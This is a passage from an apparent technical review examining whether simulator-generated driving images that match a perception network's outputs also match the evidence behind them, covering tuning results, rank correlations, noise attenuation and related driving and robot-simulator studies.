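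| Steering | Output-guided | 0.247 | 3.64 |
| Steering | Evidence-guided | 0.245 | 3.36 |
| Steering | Concept-guided | 0.281 | 3.36 |
| Drivable area | Baseline | 0.384 | 1.50 |
| Drivable area | Output-guided | 0.442 | 1.49 |
| Drivable area | Evidence-guided | 0.494 | 1.56 |
| Drivable area | Concept-guided | 0.469 | 1.43 |
| Lane lines | Baseline | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Lane lines | Output-guided | 0.116 | 0.133 |
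| Lane lines | Evidence-guided | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| Lane lines | Concept-guided | 0.119 | 0.134 |

Output-guided tuning for drivable area raised output agreement from 0.384 to 0.442, but the evidence behind the outputs came no closer, with the distance staying at about 0.00015.

For lane lines, agreement rose by only 0.002, too little to support any conclusion about the effects of matching outputs. For steering, agreement fell, as it had on the highway frame in December. Output-guided tuning moved the steering outputs further apart in both studies, which is suspicious because the studies tuned their generators in very different ways. The steering network may be a bad target for this kind of tuning, though neither study establishes why.

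The generators' labels also predict their results poorly. Of the four generators in the table, the evidence-guided one has the best drivable-area agreement, but its distance is slightly worse than the baseline's. Safaei and colleagues trained only one generator per configuration, so some of the differences between generators may come from chance in training, as they did between the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues. Testing on more pairs would not remove those differences.

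### Broken images with high agreement

The three generators tuned for steering produced images that hardly resemble their targets. On SSIM, a standard similarity score on which identical images get 1, the baseline generator averaged 0.59 and these three about 0.25. Safaei and colleagues suspected they might have looked at one unlucky frame, so they ran a fresh check on 12 source frames. They counted an image as a failure if its SSIM was below 0.40 or its average pixel error was above 18% of the brightness range. All 36 images from the three generators failed. The pattern also held on the two drives not used to train the generators, where the three averaged an SSIM of 0.24 and the other seven averaged 0.54.

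The team blames instability in the steering objective or its settings rather than ControlNet, because the generators tuned for the two YOLOP heads stayed close to their targets. The search for decisive evidence can't be the whole cause, since the output-guided steering generator was trained without it and still failed.

The broken generators still did well on some measures of output agreement. The table shows their results on the drivable-area head, which nobody had tuned them for.

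| Generator | Similarity to target (SSIM) | Drivable-area agreement | Drivable-area distance (units of 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.595 | 0.384 | 1.50 |
| Output-guided, drivable area | 0.527 | 0.442 | 1.49 |
| Output-guided, steering (broken) | 0.245 | 0.514 | 1.96 |
| Evidence-guided, steering (broken) | 0.250 | 0.583 | 1.58 |
| Concept-guided, steering (broken) | 0.256 | 0.430 | 1.62 |

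The output-guided steering generator raised drivable-area agreement to 0.514, but it also raised the average distance by 31%. The evidence-guided steering generator had the highest drivable-area agreement of all ten generators, at 0.583. It also had the highest lane-line agreement, at 0.160 compared with 0.114 for the baseline, but its lane-line distance was 47% higher than the baseline's. A tester who chose a generator by output agreement on either YOLOP head would have picked this one, even though its pictures are visibly flawed.

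Mask overlap may explain part of this. In most driving footage, the road fills the lower middle of the frame. If the drivable-area head tends to mark that region whenever an image is unclear, its mask for even a very bad synthetic image will overlap reasonably well with the mask for a photograph of an ordinary street. Giving the head blurred or scrambled frames would be an easy way to test this guess.

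These cases show that a high agreement score can mean very little. The agreement was an accident of tuning for something else, so these aren't examples of tuning data to make a system's outputs agree and spoiling its evidence in the process. They are also easy to catch, because anyone who looks at the images will reject them. A generator with the same fault but convincing images would be much more dangerous.

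### No significant gain from evidence-guided tuning

In November, Safaei and colleagues compared each of the nine tuned generators with the baseline on the 96 pairs and found no significant improvement in decisive evidence for any of the three systems. The December averages had suggested that tuning for the evidence as well as the outputs works, which would make it the obvious remedy if tuning for outputs alone leaves the evidence unchanged.

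They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size to check whether improvements outweigh deteriorations or the reverse. They then applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, because some will look impressive by chance. They also reported effect sizes, calculated by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, so a negative value means a smaller distance. Even for the most favourable generator, the effect was +0.05 for steering, −0.11 for drivable area and +0.02 for lane lines, so only drivable area improved.

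The 95% intervals around these effects all include zero, and some are as wide as 0.25 in either direction. The team rightly calls this a null result at limited power and doesn't claim that evidence-guided tuning is equivalent to the baseline. With 96 independent pairs, a simple paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.29 standard deviations or larger, and Holm's correction raises that threshold. For drivable area, 0.29 standard deviations is roughly 12% of the baseline distance, so the test would most likely have missed a true improvement of 5%.

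To detect an effect of 0.11 with the same reliability, the team would need about 650 independent pairs. Only 950 KITTI pairs meet the benchmark's size requirement, and far fewer than 650 of them are independent because they are successive frames from three drives, so a firmer answer would require new recordings.

The concept-guided generator for drivable area showed the strongest evidence of an improvement. It had the lowest average decisive-feature distance for that head, 0.000143, and its concept distance was 18% below the baseline's (0.0000835 against 0.000102). But the concept-guided generators were trained partly to reduce concept distance, and the result didn't hold after the correction.

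### Why the two studies disagree

Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that their November result conflicts with their December one, and they name two changes that might explain it. In December, a lightweight calibrator adjusted the generator's parameters, whereas in November they retrained all of ControlNet's weights, and that many weights may be harder to steer with a signal as noisy as decisive evidence. The evaluation also changed, from a larger set of pairs with an 80/20 split to the 96 pairs with exactly matching dimensions.

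At least two more things changed between the studies, and one of them could resolve the contradiction. The December baseline was an untuned generator, while the November baseline had already been trained to reproduce its target images. If better-looking images account for most of the fall in distance, evidence-guided tuning would beat an untuned generator, as it did in December, but would not beat one already trained on reconstruction, which matches the November result. Both results would then be correct, and the evidence term would have contributed little to either.

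The group also switched from masks to small colour changes as the basis of its decisive maps. A calibrator could bring the masks closer together without affecting the colour changes.

Part of the difference may also come from the choice of scenes, which can change the distances more than any of the tuning did. On the two drives that the generators had never seen, the average drivable-area distance over all ten generators was 0.000097, lower than any single generator's average on the main benchmark. Safaei and colleagues had found a similar gap for Virtual KITTI 2's own frames, which involved no tuning. The 90th percentile of the drivable-area concept distance was 0.000399 on the three main drives and 0.000167 on the other two.

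Safaei and colleagues propose to separate their two explanations by running the lightweight December calibrator on the November pairs, but leave this for future work. If the distance falls, the retraining of ControlNet is the more likely reason for the null result, and if it doesn't, the evaluation becomes more suspect. With little extra effort, the same experiment could also isolate any further gain from the evidence term, by adding a calibrator tuned for appearance alone and another tuned for appearance and outputs. Computing both kinds of map for every image would show whether the measure matters, and training each calibrator several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

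### Unchanged, worse or better

Only three results directly address what happens to a system's evidence when tuning brings that system's own outputs closer together, and they differ. On the highway frame, the evidence moved further apart for drivable area and closer together for lane lines. In the ten-generator benchmark, the evidence for drivable area stayed the same distance apart.

The unchanged result is the best supported, because it averages 96 pairs and concerns the one head for which a second explanation method largely agrees with the decisive maps. The reported effect sizes suggest that this average is uncertain by about a tenth in either direction, or somewhat more because neighbouring frames are so alike. A change as large as the 16% in the December frame would therefore probably have shown up. But the result comes from one generator from one training run, which raised agreement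 by only 0.058, to a level at which the two road masks share less than half of their combined area. Nobody yet knows whether the evidence would change if tuning brought the outputs very close.

The evidence that the internal match got worse is weaker. The increase in distance for drivable area on the highway frame comes from a single atypical pair whose outputs nearly matched before tuning. Some of the increases among the broken generators are larger, and all of them are based on 96 pairs. But any severe damage to an image can increase the distance, and the two explanation methods' results hardly agree for steering and lane lines, where the largest increases occurred.

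The lane-line result on the highway frame and the December averages for evidence-guided tuning suggest that the evidence matched better after tuning. The lane-line result is as fragile as the drivable-area one. The averages are probably real improvements over an untuned generator, but the evidence term is much less likely to have produced them, since appearance and outputs improved at the same time and the effect didn't reappear against a stronger baseline. An engineer who has tuned her generator until the outputs agree therefore has no good reason to assume that the evidence agrees too. For now, she would still have to measure it after tuning, even if she added an evidence term to the loss.

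## Reading the rank correlations

Measuring decisive evidence requires a search on every image and access to the system's gradients, so an engineer would like to infer the result from something easier to measure. If the pairs with good output agreement were also the pairs with similar evidence, she could measure agreement alone. The Warwick group used rank correlations to test this in December 2025 and again in November 2026.

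### A worked example with five scenes

Spearman's rank correlation, or ρ (rho), depends only on the order in which two measures put the same cases. The tester ranks the cases from lowest to highest on each measure and takes the difference d between each case's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of cases. The five scenes below are invented.

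| Scene | Output agreement | Rank | Decisive-feature distance (units of 0.0001) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 | 16 |
| B | 0.65 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.35 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.20 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 16 |

The squares add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7.

High agreement and low distance are both desirable, so a negative ρ means that the two tend to improve together. If ρ were −1, ranking pairs by their outputs would also rank them by their evidence, and the engineer would not need the decisive maps. A positive ρ would mean that pairs with better-matched outputs tend to have worse-matched evidence.

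Five scenes are too few to establish a correlation. Of the 120 possible orders of the distances, 28 would give a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in one direction or the other, so a random order would do so about 23% of the time.

### The published correlations

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) published the December figures in *Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap*, another version of *Quantifying Fidelity*. The November figures are from *Mechanism Parity*. Each cell gives the correlation between output agreement and decisive-feature distance, with a 95% interval in brackets where the group published one.

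| Data | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, untuned images | −0.208 (−0.40 to −0.01) | −0.088 (−0.28 to +0.11) | +0.133 (−0.08 to +0.33) |
| November 2026, 96 pairs, ten generators | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) |
| November 2026, 60 pairs from two held-out drives | −0.072 | −0.051 | −0.019 |
| The same 60 pairs, evidence measured with plain gradients | −0.054 (−0.131 to +0.024) | −0.117 (−0.196 to −0.036) | −0.294 (−0.367 to −0.219) |

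All twelve correlations are weak, and two of them are positive. To see how weak they are, suppose a tester picks two synthetic images at random from the 96-pair benchmark and guesses that the one with better drivable-area agreement also has the smaller distance. If the two measures are jointly normal, she will be right about 55% of the time. For lane lines, she will be right about 53% of the time. For steering, she will be right about 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

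The 96-pair results don't depend much on how the group computed the distance. When Safaei and colleagues divided the maps for 36 of the pairs into coarser or finer grids, no correlation changed by more than 0.04. *C-DFF*, the October 2026 paper, lists average output agreement next to average concept distance but doesn't correlate the two.

### Why 960 rows are not 960 observations

In the November benchmark, each driving system has 960 rows of data, one for each of ten generators on each of 96 pairs. The ten synthetic images for a pair are all compared with the same photograph, and so with the same output and decisive map. If an odd shadow in the photograph distorts its map, all ten distances will probably be large, and the ten rows will repeat the effect of that one shadow.

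Counting such rows separately is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* points out that two blood samples from one rat still give a sample size of one. Safaei and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier significance test on the 960 rows. They say the test overstated the results, and they no longer rely on it.

They now use a *clustered bootstrap*. A program draws 96 pairs at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all ten rows of each pair, and recalculates ρ. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the ρ values form the interval.

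The width of the interval indicates how much independent information the rows contain. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

turns a correlation into a number whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent observations. The steering interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34, which becomes 0.100 to 0.354 on the z scale. Half its width is 0.127, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.065, so n is about 240. The same calculation gives about 240 for drivable area and 340 for lane lines. With 960 independent rows, the steering interval would have been only 0.16 to 0.28.

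Even 240 is too favorable a figure, because the bootstrap treats the 96 pairs as independent, although they come from three drives and some of the frames show nearly the same view. Resampling whole drives would in principle account for this dependence, but three drives are too few to give a useful interval.

Safaei and colleagues also collapsed the ten rows of each pair into one value and correlated those 96 values. The correlation was +0.33 for steering (0.15 to 0.49), −0.15 for drivable area, and −0.21 for lane lines (−0.39 to −0.01). The drivable-area interval had excluded zero with clustered rows, but the correlation is not significant with one value per pair (p = 0.15). The lane-line interval had included zero with clustered rows but excludes it with one value per pair. The group therefore claims no significant relation for either YOLOP head, which is sensible because significance depends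 on how the rows are handled.

The December intervals have a different problem. They are wider than the held-out split's 425 pairs would give if the pairs were independent. In that case, the steering interval would have been about −0.30 to −0.12 instead of −0.40 to −0.01. Under Fisher's transformation, the interval widths correspond to about 93 effective pairs for steering, 100 for drivable area and 89 for lane lines. The variance formula in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* includes a small extra term and changes these to 95, 100 and 90.

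Safaei and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used for the correlations. They may have used a sample of about 100, perhaps because the searches were slow, or they may have used all 425 and widened the intervals because neighbouring frames are alike. Either would be reasonable, but a reader who assumes 425 independent pairs will think the December results are more precise than they are.

For the held-out drives, the November study resampled rows rather than pairs, so those intervals are too narrow. The group therefore does not treat any of these correlations as different from zero. This may be too cautious for lane lines measured with gradients. If the 600 rows held only as much information as 60 independent ones, the interval around −0.294 would still run from about −0.51 to −0.04. However, the 60 frames come from just two drives, so they probably hold less information than 60 independent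 rows would.

### The steering sign flip

The steering correlation went from −0.208 in December to +0.22 in November. The two values are about 3.5 standard errors apart on Fisher's scale, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the published intervals are about right.

Between the two studies, the group changed the synthetic images, the pairs and the way it makes decisive maps. The steering search is the least dependable of the three, since half of the steering searches that Safaei and colleagues checked in October missed their target by a wide margin. Nobody has rerun the December images with the November search.

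A simpler explanation may be that Safaei and colleagues correlated output loss instead of output fidelity. The December paper defines output fidelity as a score that is better when it is higher. The table just before the correlations, however, reports output loss, which is better when it is lower, and it is unclear which one the correlation table uses. If it uses the loss, all three December signs need reversing. Steering would become +0.208, almost the same as in November, and lane lines would become −0.133, close to November's −0.09. Drivable area would become +0.088, opposite in sign to November's −0.14. Two systems would then match in sign instead of one. This is only a guess, which the group could settle by publishing the script.

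If the positive November correlation is real, it needs explaining, because better-matched outputs should not go with worse-matched evidence. The size of the maps is one possible explanation, but when Safaei and colleagues recalculated the correlations with a distance that ignores total size, and again with a cosine distance, none changed by more than 0.05. Size could matter because, where the steering network barely responds to the image, its outputs will agree and the search will need large alterations to change them. Those alterations produce large map values, and therefore large distances.

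The three broken generators tuned for steering aren't responsible either. Without them, the steering correlation rises to +0.29 (0.12 to 0.43), while the correlations for drivable area and lane lines shrink to −0.07 and −0.06. Safaei and colleagues write that removing the broken generators weakens the apparent coupling, but this is true only of the two YOLOP heads.

On the two held-out drives, the steering correlation is close to zero (−0.072). The positive relation may therefore be specific to the three main drives, or to images from generators trained on those drives. An engineer has no reason to treat good steering agreement as either a warning sign or a reassurance.

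### Appearance and internal features

Two other easily computed measures might predict the evidence. An engineer could check how closely the synthetic image resembles its target, or compare the network's internal features on the two images.

On the main benchmark, Safaei and colleagues found only weak correlations between the decisive-feature distance and two other measures. The correlation with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, was at most 0.22 in either direction for any system. The correlation with the cosine distance between internal features, taken from the steering network's convolutional layers and a middle layer of YOLOP, was at most 0.20. These results support the complaint that comparing all features counts many that have no effect on the decision, though noise in the distances would also lower the correlations.

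Drivable area was the one exception on the held-out drives. Its correlation between SSIM, the standard similarity score, and the distance was −0.405, compared with +0.052 for steering and −0.006 for lane lines. Images that looked more like their targets tended to have more similar drivable-area evidence. By the same conversion as before, a tester who guessed that the image with the higher SSIM in a pair had the smaller distance would be right about 64% of the time.

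For drivable area, a standard image score recovers some of the mechanism distance, although the paper concludes that this distance "is not recoverable from appearance". This exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because drivable area is also the only system for which two explanation methods largely agree about the distance. The other systems may therefore also have a relation between appearance and evidence that is hidden by noise.

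The broken generators may account for part of the −0.405 correlation. They supplied 180 of the 600 rows and scored far lower on SSIM than the others, and damaged images may also have larger distances. If so, the correlation mainly reflects the difference between damaged and intact images. The group doesn't report a correlation that excludes the broken generators.

### What a weak correlation can mean

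Safaei and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a real separation between outputs and evidence. This fits the theory, because a system can reach the same output in several ways. But weak correlations have at least four other possible causes, and most of them apply here to some degree.

Noise is the most obvious explanation for a low rank correlation. If the decisive maps are unreliable, the order of the distances will be partly random, and no other measure can predict the random part.

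The pairs may also cover too narrow a range of agreement. The ten generators' average lane-line agreement runs only from 0.095 to 0.160. Suppose the correlation would be −0.6 over the full range, with a straight-line relation and even scatter. If the benchmark has only a third of the full spread, the correlation falls to about −0.24. An engineer who has tuned her generator well needs to know what happens when agreement is close to 1, where the benchmark has very few lane-line pairs.

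A strong relation can also have a ρ near zero if it changes direction. If five scenes in order of rising agreement have distance ranks of 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4, the distance falls and then rises, and ρ is only −0.1. Something similar could happen with drivable area if very bad images also produce high agreement, as they did for the broken generators.

Finally, pooling can mix groups with different relations. Across the published averages for the ten generators, the rank correlation between drivable-area agreement and distance is about +0.36, so generators with better agreement tended to have worse evidence. Excluding the three broken generators reverses the sign, giving a correlation of about −0.19. Neither figure means much with so few generators.

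Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show how such parts combine. For data in large clusters, the overall correlation is approximately

ρ(overall) ≈ ρ(between) × √(Iₓ × Iᵧ) + ρ(within) × √((1 − Iₓ)(1 − Iᵧ)).

Here, each pair and its ten synthetic images form a cluster. The between-cluster correlation compares typical values for different pairs, and the within-cluster correlation compares the ten images of the same pair. Iₓ and Iᵧ measure how similar a cluster's rows are on each of the two measures, with 1 meaning identical. In one example, the two correlations are strong but opposite in sign, and the overall correlation is zero.

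A tester deciding which streets to inspect needs the between-cluster correlation, because she wants to know whether streets with matching outputs also have matching evidence. An engineer choosing a generator needs the within-cluster correlation, because she holds the street fixed and varies the image.

The November study reports the overall correlations and those calculated with one value per pair, which are close to between-cluster correlations. If both I values were 0.5, the overall correlation would be the average of the between-cluster and within-cluster correlations. The within-cluster correlation would then be about +0.11 for steering, −0.13 for drivable area and +0.03 for lane lines. The 0.5 is an assumption, but Safaei and colleagues could calculate the real values from data they already have.

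### How much a noisy measure could hide

In 1904, Charles Spearman worked out how much measurement noise weakens a correlation. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, states the formula, which can be rearranged as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than noise. Low reliability can make a measured correlation much weaker than the true one. *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues* (2015) compares levels of mRNA, the working copies of genes, with levels of the proteins made from them. The measured correlation across tissues was 0.29, which means mRNA levels explained about 8% of the variation in protein levels. After correcting for noise, the researchers estimated that mRNA explains about half of that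 variation, though they warn that this estimate is uncertain.

The correlation between two independent, equally reliable measurements of the same quantity equals their reliability. For the decisive-feature distance, the closest available estimate of this correlation is the agreement between the search and plain gradients, which was only 0.128 for steering. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so output agreement has almost no measurement noise and its reliability can be set to 1.

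Even if the true steering correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would then be at most √0.128, or about 0.36. The table gives this ceiling for each of the three systems, along with the November correlation divided by it.

| System | Agreement between methods | Highest observable correlation | Observed, 96 pairs | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.128 | 0.36 | +0.22 | +0.61 |
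| Drivable area | 0.874 | 0.93 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Lane lines | 0.109 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.27 |

On these assumptions, a steering correlation of +0.22 is compatible with a fairly strong relation in the wrong direction, and a lane-line correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a moderate one in the right direction. The correction hardly changes the drivable-area result, moving the strong end of its interval from −0.26 to −0.28. A strong relation between drivable-area outputs and evidence is therefore unlikely on this benchmark, which makes drivable area the best support for a real separation between the two.

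The corrected steering value is very uncertain because the interval for the agreement between methods runs from 0.044 to 0.210. The corrected correlation is +0.48 at the upper end of that interval and an impossible value above 1 at the lower end. Moss describes a similar case from research on children's self-image, where the formula gives 1.03, and warns against concluding that two measures capture the same thing when sampling error could explain the result. In Moss's simulations, the usual intervals for corrected correlations, which treat the reliabilities as known, were much too narrow for samples below 200.

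The calculation also depends on several assumptions that may be wrong:

- **Both methods estimate the same quantity.** They may not, because gradients describe much smaller changes than the search makes.
- **They are equally reliable.** Their agreement is really the square root of the product of their two reliabilities. If the search had a reliability of 0.8 and gradients only 0.02, the agreement would still be about 0.13, but the ceiling for the search would be 0.89.
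- **Their errors are independent.** The search itself follows gradients, so the methods may share errors. That would raise their agreement and make the ceiling look higher than it is.
- **Reliability is the same on all the drives.** The agreement figures come from the two held-out drives, and the correlations in the table come from the other three.

Spearman's formula also assumes ordinary linear correlations, so applying it to ranks is an approximation.

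Repeated searches give a very different ceiling, because the steering maps from different restarts had an average rank correlation of 0.82. If the distances were as repeatable as the maps, the ceiling would be about 0.91, and random variation in the search could lower the correlation only slightly. The weak steering correlation would then have to come from a real separation or from a consistent search bias that restarts can't reveal. The 0.36 is therefore a sign of how little the steering result can establish rather than a firm limit.

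### Comparing scenes and tuning a generator

All of these correlations compare existing images. An engineer who tunes her generator changes the images, and she can't predict the effect of that change from a correlation across scenes.

Suppose four streets have output agreements of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and distances of 2, 4, 1 and 3. The rank correlation between the two measures is zero. Tuning the generator then raises the agreement by 0.2 and lowers the distance by 0.5 on every street. Both measures have improved, but the correlation is still zero because the streets' order on each measure hasn't changed.

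A strong correlation can mislead her in the other direction. An empty, evenly lit road is easy to render, so both its outputs and its evidence may match well, while both may match badly at a crowded junction. This would produce a strongly negative ρ. But the junction stays just as crowded when the generator is tuned to match outputs there, and the optimiser may achieve that match by brightening an irrelevant patch.

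The correlations therefore indicate how well a tester can use output agreement to pick out pairs with similar evidence. For drivable area, she can do so only slightly better than by chance. Tuning experiments are needed to test whether making the outputs match also makes the evidence match. When this was tried on a single highway frame, the drivable-area outputs became more similar, but the evidence became less similar.

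### The 426 disagreements

Safaei and colleagues also counted the cases that worry them most, in which an image does well on appearance and outputs but badly on evidence. Three systems, ten generators and 96 pairs give 2,880 cases. They gave each case an apparent-fidelity rank, the average of its ranks on SSIM and output agreement, and a mismatch rank, the worse of its ranks on decisive-feature distance and concept distance. Of the 2,880 cases, 426 (14.8%) ranked high on both.

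Even when two rankings are unrelated, some cases will be high on both. To estimate how many, the group shuffled one ranking against the other and got an average of 13.5%, or about 389 cases. The observed count was about 37 cases higher. If apparent fidelity were a good guide to the evidence, the count would have been far below 389, so the result weighs against using it as a guide. It doesn't show that simulated images have a special tendency to look right and be wrong.

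The group calls the excess small but significant because 95% of the shuffles gave between 12.6% and 14.3%. About 2,880 independent cases would give a range this narrow. But the cases share photographs, and for the correlations, each system's 960 rows carried only as much information as about 240 to 340 independent rows. If these cases carry as much information as about a quarter as many independent ones, the range roughly doubles, to between 11.8% and 15.2%, which includes the observed 14.8%.

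The excess over chance is also uneven across the three systems. There were 163 disagreements for steering (17.0% of its cases), 147 for lane lines (15.3%) and 116 for drivable area (12.1%). If the chance rate is about 13.5% for each system, drivable area had fewer disagreements than expected by chance. Most of the excess comes from steering, where the correlation has the wrong sign and the distances are hardest to trust.

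*Mechanism Parity* is inconsistent about when Safaei and colleagues chose the rule. It first calls the analysis "post-hoc", meaning devised after seeing results, but later calls the same rule "pre-registered", meaning fixed in advance. Both could be true if the group wrote the rule after the main results but before picking the example images. The order matters because someone who has seen the data can choose, even unintentionally, a definition of "high" that gives a more striking count. The comparison with shuffled rankings reduces this risk, since it applies the same rule to the real and shuffled rankings, but can't remove it when the whole excess is 37 cases.

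## Evidence from other driving studies, robots and language-model agents

If synthetic data can match a system's outputs without matching the evidence behind them, groups other than Warwick's should find the same in other systems. Most of these groups measure only what a system does, so their results can show that a difference exists despite matching behaviour, but not what the difference is.

### A measure that tracked errors but not attention

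Lambertenghi and Stocco asked whether a neural network that makes simulated images look real also makes a driving system behave as it does on real ones. They compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with masks of the vehicles and measured the detector's error on the same images, so their study covers behaviour and, in part, mechanism.

For vehicle detection, they used 1,064 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI and two image translators: CycleGAN, which restyles the simulated frame, and pix2pix, which generates an image from a map of labelled objects, much as the Warwick group's ControlNet does. They saved each translator at three stages of training and ran YOLOv3, a public object detector, on the translated images.

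They then correlated the detector's errors with many measures of image quality. None of the existing measures for single images worked consistently, so they built their own. It uses a segmentation network, fine-tuned on the driving scenes, to label vehicles, and measures how much the labels for the translated image differ from those for the original. The table shows the range of correlations across the three stages of pix2pix. All four measures increase as the images differ more, so a positive correlation means that worse images go with larger errors, as a tester would hope.

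| Image measure | Correlation with prediction error | Correlation with attention error |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle labels only (tuned to the task) | +0.49 to +0.57 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Labels for vehicles, road, surroundings and sky | +0.01 to +0.26 | +0.11 to +0.36 |
| Features from a general image classifier | +0.16 to +0.29 | +0.17 to +0.36 |
| Squared pixel difference | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.00 to +0.16 |

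The measure that best predicted the detector's mistakes had the opposite relationship with its attention. Images with badly drawn vehicles led to more detection errors, but the heatmaps on those images overlapped slightly better with the vehicles. An engineer who used this measure to choose images would tend to get fewer detection errors but slightly worse attention. The general classifier's features weakly predicted both kinds of error in the expected direction, so the two can increase together.

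The correlations of about −0.2 are small but unlikely to be due to sampling noise. A correlation of −0.24 would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if the 1,064 frames held only as much information as about 70 independent frames.

The attention error could produce the wrong sign, though, because it only counts mismatched pixels. Suppose vehicles cover 5% of the frame. A heatmap that covers all of them plus another 10% of the frame has an error of 10%. A blank heatmap, from a detector that found nothing, has an error of only 5%. Very bad images could therefore improve the attention score by preventing the detector from finding anything. Lambertenghi and Stocco don't test this, and one of their illustrated scenes suggests the opposite. The detector missed more vehicles on the worse translation, and its attention was also less focused.

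They also don't report the correlation between prediction error and attention error, the figure that matters most for mechanism parity. It can't be worked out from the others. If a third measure correlates at 0.57 with one quantity and −0.24 with the other, the correlation between the two can be anything from −0.93 to +0.66.

Realism measures look more promising for comparing whole translators than for comparing individual scenes. Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far two sets of images differ in the features of a general image classifier, correlated at 0.86 with the detector's average attention error and at 0.54 with its average prediction error. These figures are rough because they come from only about half a dozen sets of images. Still, a broad measure of realism may help an engineer reject a bad generator, even if it can't be used to identify which scenes to distrust.

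Only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced images on which the detector's prediction errors were statistically indistinguishable from those on photographs. The paper's result for attention errors is unclear. It reports that no set of images differed significantly from the photographs, but gives p-values below 0.05, which would mean that every set did. In that case, the images from that CycleGAN would be an example of matching prediction errors without matching attention.

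Lambertenghi and Stocco repeated the study with a lane-keeping network on a model car, using 197 pairs that they aligned by hand. Their task-tuned measure, now based on the road alone, again followed the network's output, correlating with steering error at 0.31 to 0.44 for all six sets of translated images. It had no reliable relation to the network's attention, as its correlations with attention error ranged from −0.45 to +0.10.

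This is useful support for the Warwick results because the research group, detector and explanation method are all different. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because the vehicle pairs come from the same five KITTI drives.

### When better images do bring better agreement

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, found a much closer link between image quality and a system's output. They used a neural renderer, a network that learns a 3D scene from recorded camera images and can then draw it from new viewpoints. The trees and buildings come from the recording, so nobody has to place them by hand. The team held some of the recorded frames out of training and rendered the same views, which gives more closely matched pairs of real and rendered images than Virtual KITTI does.

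They tested three detectors that locate objects in 3D on 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. To measure *detection agreement*, they scored each detector's results on the rendered images as if its results on the real images were correct, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. A score of 100 means that the detector found the same objects in both.

| Detector | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on rendered images | Detection agreement |
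|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer were almost equally accurate on the real images, but their agreement scores on the same renderings differ by 21 points. The quality of a synthetic image depends on which system processes it, as it did with the three detectors that Cheng and colleagues tuned for.

For BEVFormer, the team compared detection agreement with four image-quality scores, averaged over each driving sequence. All four were clearly related to agreement, most strongly LPIPS, a perceptual measure, and FID, which compares the features of two sets of images. This is compatible with the driving results above because Lindström and colleagues measured only behaviour. Image quality could correlate closely with a system's outputs and still be a poor guide to the evidence the system used to produce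 them. In the Warwick benchmark, LPIPS was only weakly related to decisive-feature distance. Averaging over sequences also removes much of the noise that weakens correlations between single frames.

In the same study, the team moved the virtual camera two metres to the left, so that the car appeared to straddle the edge of the road. A fourth network, MapTRv2, which maps the road's edges and markings, still placed the car inside the edge. Cars in its training data had nearly always been inside the road, and the network seems to have relied on that regularity instead of the image. Comparing real and rendered images from the original viewpoint would not have revealed this, because the car was inside the road and the network would have been right on both.

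The renderer may not have caused this, because MapTRv2 might make the same mistake on a real image from the shifted position, which nobody has. Lindström and colleagues found some evidence for this when they rotated the camera instead. At 90 degrees, MapTRv2's accuracy was 5.2 on streets it had not been trained on, and it rose to 17.3 after they added rendered views from rotated cameras to the training data. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the network's lack of training on such views.

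They also suggest training the detectors to tolerate the renderer's artefacts. Further training FCOS3D with some rendered images raised its detection agreement from 46.3 to 58.7 but lowered its accuracy on real images by one point. Unlike calibration, this method narrows the gap by changing the system under test, so a tester can use it only if the retrained detector is the one that will go into the car.

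### How robot researchers score a simulator

Robot researchers have collected far more paired results than driving researchers, mostly for robot arms. They test *policies*, networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bowl" and produce movements. A policy's first movement changes the images it receives next, so a real run and a simulated one soon diverge. Researchers then have no matching frames to compare, so they compare scores.

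These studies usually report two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the pairs of real and simulated scores fit a straight line. A constant error doesn't change *r*, so a simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate can still have an *r* of 1.

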